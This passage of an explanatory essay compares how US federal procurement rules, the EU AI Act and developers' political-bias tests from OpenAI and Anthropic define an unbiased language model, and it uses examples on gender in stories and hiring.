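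Neutrality in this narrower sense is possible, but a developer who claims it has to say what the model is neutral between and by what rule. "The recommendation does not depend on the applicant's gender" is a better claim than "the model is unbiased", partly because it can be shown to be false. It also shows which rule the developer chose, which answers some of the worry about the God trick.

But specifying a baseline does not justify it. A developer could announce that its model's stories match the corpus, pass every test of that claim, and still produce 20 women in 100 stories. A critic who wanted equal numbers would have to argue about what stories are for, since the developer had hidden nothing. The developer would need a better reason for matching the corpus than that the model had learned from it.

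## How governments and developers define an unbiased model

A government that wants to buy only "unbiased" models has to define the word in a rule that officials can apply, and developers have to define it when they write a test. Each rule or test needs a baseline, even if nobody states it.

### Federal purchases in the United States

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies sell to the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

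- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

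The order does not define "neutral" or "ideological dogma", but its opening lists what it counts as DEI. The list includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of Trump's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures. People made similar complaints about Gemini in 2024.

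The baseline for a picture of the Founding Fathers is the historical record, but the baseline for a story about an engineer depends on what "manipulation" means. On one natural reading, a developer manipulates the share of women only by deliberately changing it from what the model learned. That would make the training corpus the default among the five baselines. A model that made the engineer a woman in 20 of 100 stories would pass, but one that its developer had secretly trained to do so in 50 might not.

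The word "intentionally" also makes the order apply more clearly to some corrections than to the prejudice they are meant to correct, because models learn many stereotypes that no developer intended. A false statement about women would break the truth-seeking principle, but a habit of making nurses women in fiction would not, because it involves no false statement.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official asks a model why American employers offered more interviews to applicants with European American names than to equally qualified applicants with African American names. A truthful answer should probably discuss unconscious bias, which researchers have proposed as one explanation, but the order treats incorporating that concept as a form of DEI. Describing the explanation without endorsing it seems the most sensible way to follow both principles, though the order does not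 distinguish describing a concept from endorsing it.

### How agencies check

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for hidden prompts, details of filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no pass mark and does not name a test for racism or sexism.

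Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must apply the guidance to language models. For image generators, they need only use it "where practicable" to decide which documents to request, although Trump's first example was about images. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" and dropped the exception for judgments that a user requests or can see. Read literally, the draft would have barred developers from training a model to write a partisan speech, even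 for an official who asked for one.

Technology companies objected to several parts of a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final version mostly removed that term and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

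The government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The early draft did not require it to disclose those tests, so a vendor could have failed one without ever having seen the standard.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The softer wording did not repeal the executive order. One day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the order's principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A company that sells the same model to two agencies may therefore have to meet differently worded definitions of bias.

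### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers private companies, but its main duties on bias apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

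The main baseline is therefore the law on discrimination and fundamental rights, and the duty applies whether or not anyone intended the bias. But representative data can conflict with that law, as in Fazelpour and Danks's university example, where accurate records reflect racism. Article 10 also requires developers to consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For an admissions program, that could include whether exam scores reflect ability. The Act requires developers to think about the baseline but does not specify one.

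Testing for bias can require sensitive information. A company that wants to compare error rates for Black and white applicants has to know each applicant's race, but EU privacy law puts special restrictions on data about race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex is not on that list, so comparing women with men is legally easier.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote and widened the AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias. A company may process sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be good enough. It must protect the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A swap test with invented names doesn't need anyone's real race, so a company that can find the problem that way should not qualify for the exception. But measuring how often a system wrongly rejects real applicants requires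 information about those applicants.

The exception previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. Since 27 July 2026, it has also covered organisations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI, which would include ordinary chatbots. According to the preamble to the omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, bias can arise in those cases too, for example when a public authority uses a program to assess permit applications. The wider exception allows these organisations to look for bias but does not require them to.

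The same law delayed the high-risk duties, so the duty to examine hiring data for bias is not yet in force. The high-risk duties will apply to systems such as hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

European standards bodies are drafting standards for how companies should carry out these checks. A November 2026 draft, which the German standards institute lists as *Artificial Intelligence – Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Companies would therefore help set the standard for their own products. That is reasonable for a choice such as how many engineers in a story are women, but a product would be unlikely to fail a vague specification.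 The law would still limit what a company could specify for a hiring tool.

### Developers' tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests that define bias in terms of political sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The standard was an answer with none of these faults, however the user worded the question.

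OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed political bias. That figure covers all replies, including recipes and code, so the rate for political questions would be higher.

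One objection is that questions with opposite slants, such as "Why do employers refuse to promote qualified women?" and "Why do employers promote unqualified women to fill quotas?", make different assumptions, and the evidence for each may differ. A truthful model should correct any false assumptions in each question, so its answers should not be mirror images. OpenAI's method partly avoids this problem because it grades each answer separately, but the grader still has to distinguish correcting a false assumption from dismissing the user's view.

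Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A Claude model graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grading might favour answers in Claude's style, although two competitors scored higher than both Claude models.

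The baseline here is equal treatment of two sides in American politics, so someone has to decide which disagreements have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Few people today would call a model biased for making a better case for women's right to vote than against it, but many would have in 1900. A model could also write equally good essays for and against affirmative action and still make almost every nurse in its stories a woman. A good score on either test is not evidence that a model is free of sexism, so developers have to measure sexism separately.

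### Can a model be politically neutral?

A model's political slant can affect how it treats race and sex. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues used the political compass questionnaire to place 14 language models on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. They then trained copies of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning text.

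When the researchers used such models to detect hate speech, those trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of groups such as Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of white people and men. Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this is good evidence that its political slant can affect which hate speech a model detects. They concluded that no language model can be entirely free of political bias, which may be true, but finding bias in every model tested does not prove it.

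The questionnaire is a weak measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely instead of choosing from a list, and that small changes in wording could also alter the answers. A model's position on the compass may therefore reveal little about how it answers users' ordinary questions. The hate-speech results are more informative because they measure performance on a practical task.

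Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that full neutrality is impossible and not always desirable, partly because people disagree about what it means. But they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model could present several reasonable views or tell users about its slant, and society could have a range of models with different leanings. These methods can conflict. A model that declines to discuss whether employers discriminate against women avoids taking a side but withholds evidence that a user may need.

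### The same output under different rules

The table applies the definitions to three examples. The entries for the American order use the reading of "manipulation" given above, which does not bind the courts.

| Definition | 20 women in 100 engineer stories, as in the corpus | Secret training raises this to 50 | A hiring model marks down women with the same résumés as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Not biased | Probably biased | Biased if intended, otherwise unclear |
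| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Not covered | Not covered | Biased |
| Draft European standard | Biased if the company specified 50 | Not biased if the company specified 50 | Biased if the company specified equal treatment |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's political tests | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The sharpest disagreement is over the stories. If a company specifies equal numbers of women and men, its own rule requires the change from 20 to 50, but the American order may forbid it. The laws do not directly conflict, because the EU does not require anyone to balance the engineers in fiction. The company could reduce the problem in the United States by telling users about its rule, since the order allows judgments that users can readily see. Even with disclosure, an official might argue that the rule favours DEI.

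The definitions are closer on hiring. The American order lists discrimination by sex as a form of DEI, and the EU requires developers to act against illegal discrimination, so removing a penalty on women's scores should be acceptable under both. Adding points to women's scores until women make up half the shortlist is riskier, because Article 10 does not prescribe that remedy and it could count as sex discrimination under the order. If a developer adjusted a model to comply with European law, an American agency could, under OMB's guidance, ask it to disclose the change.
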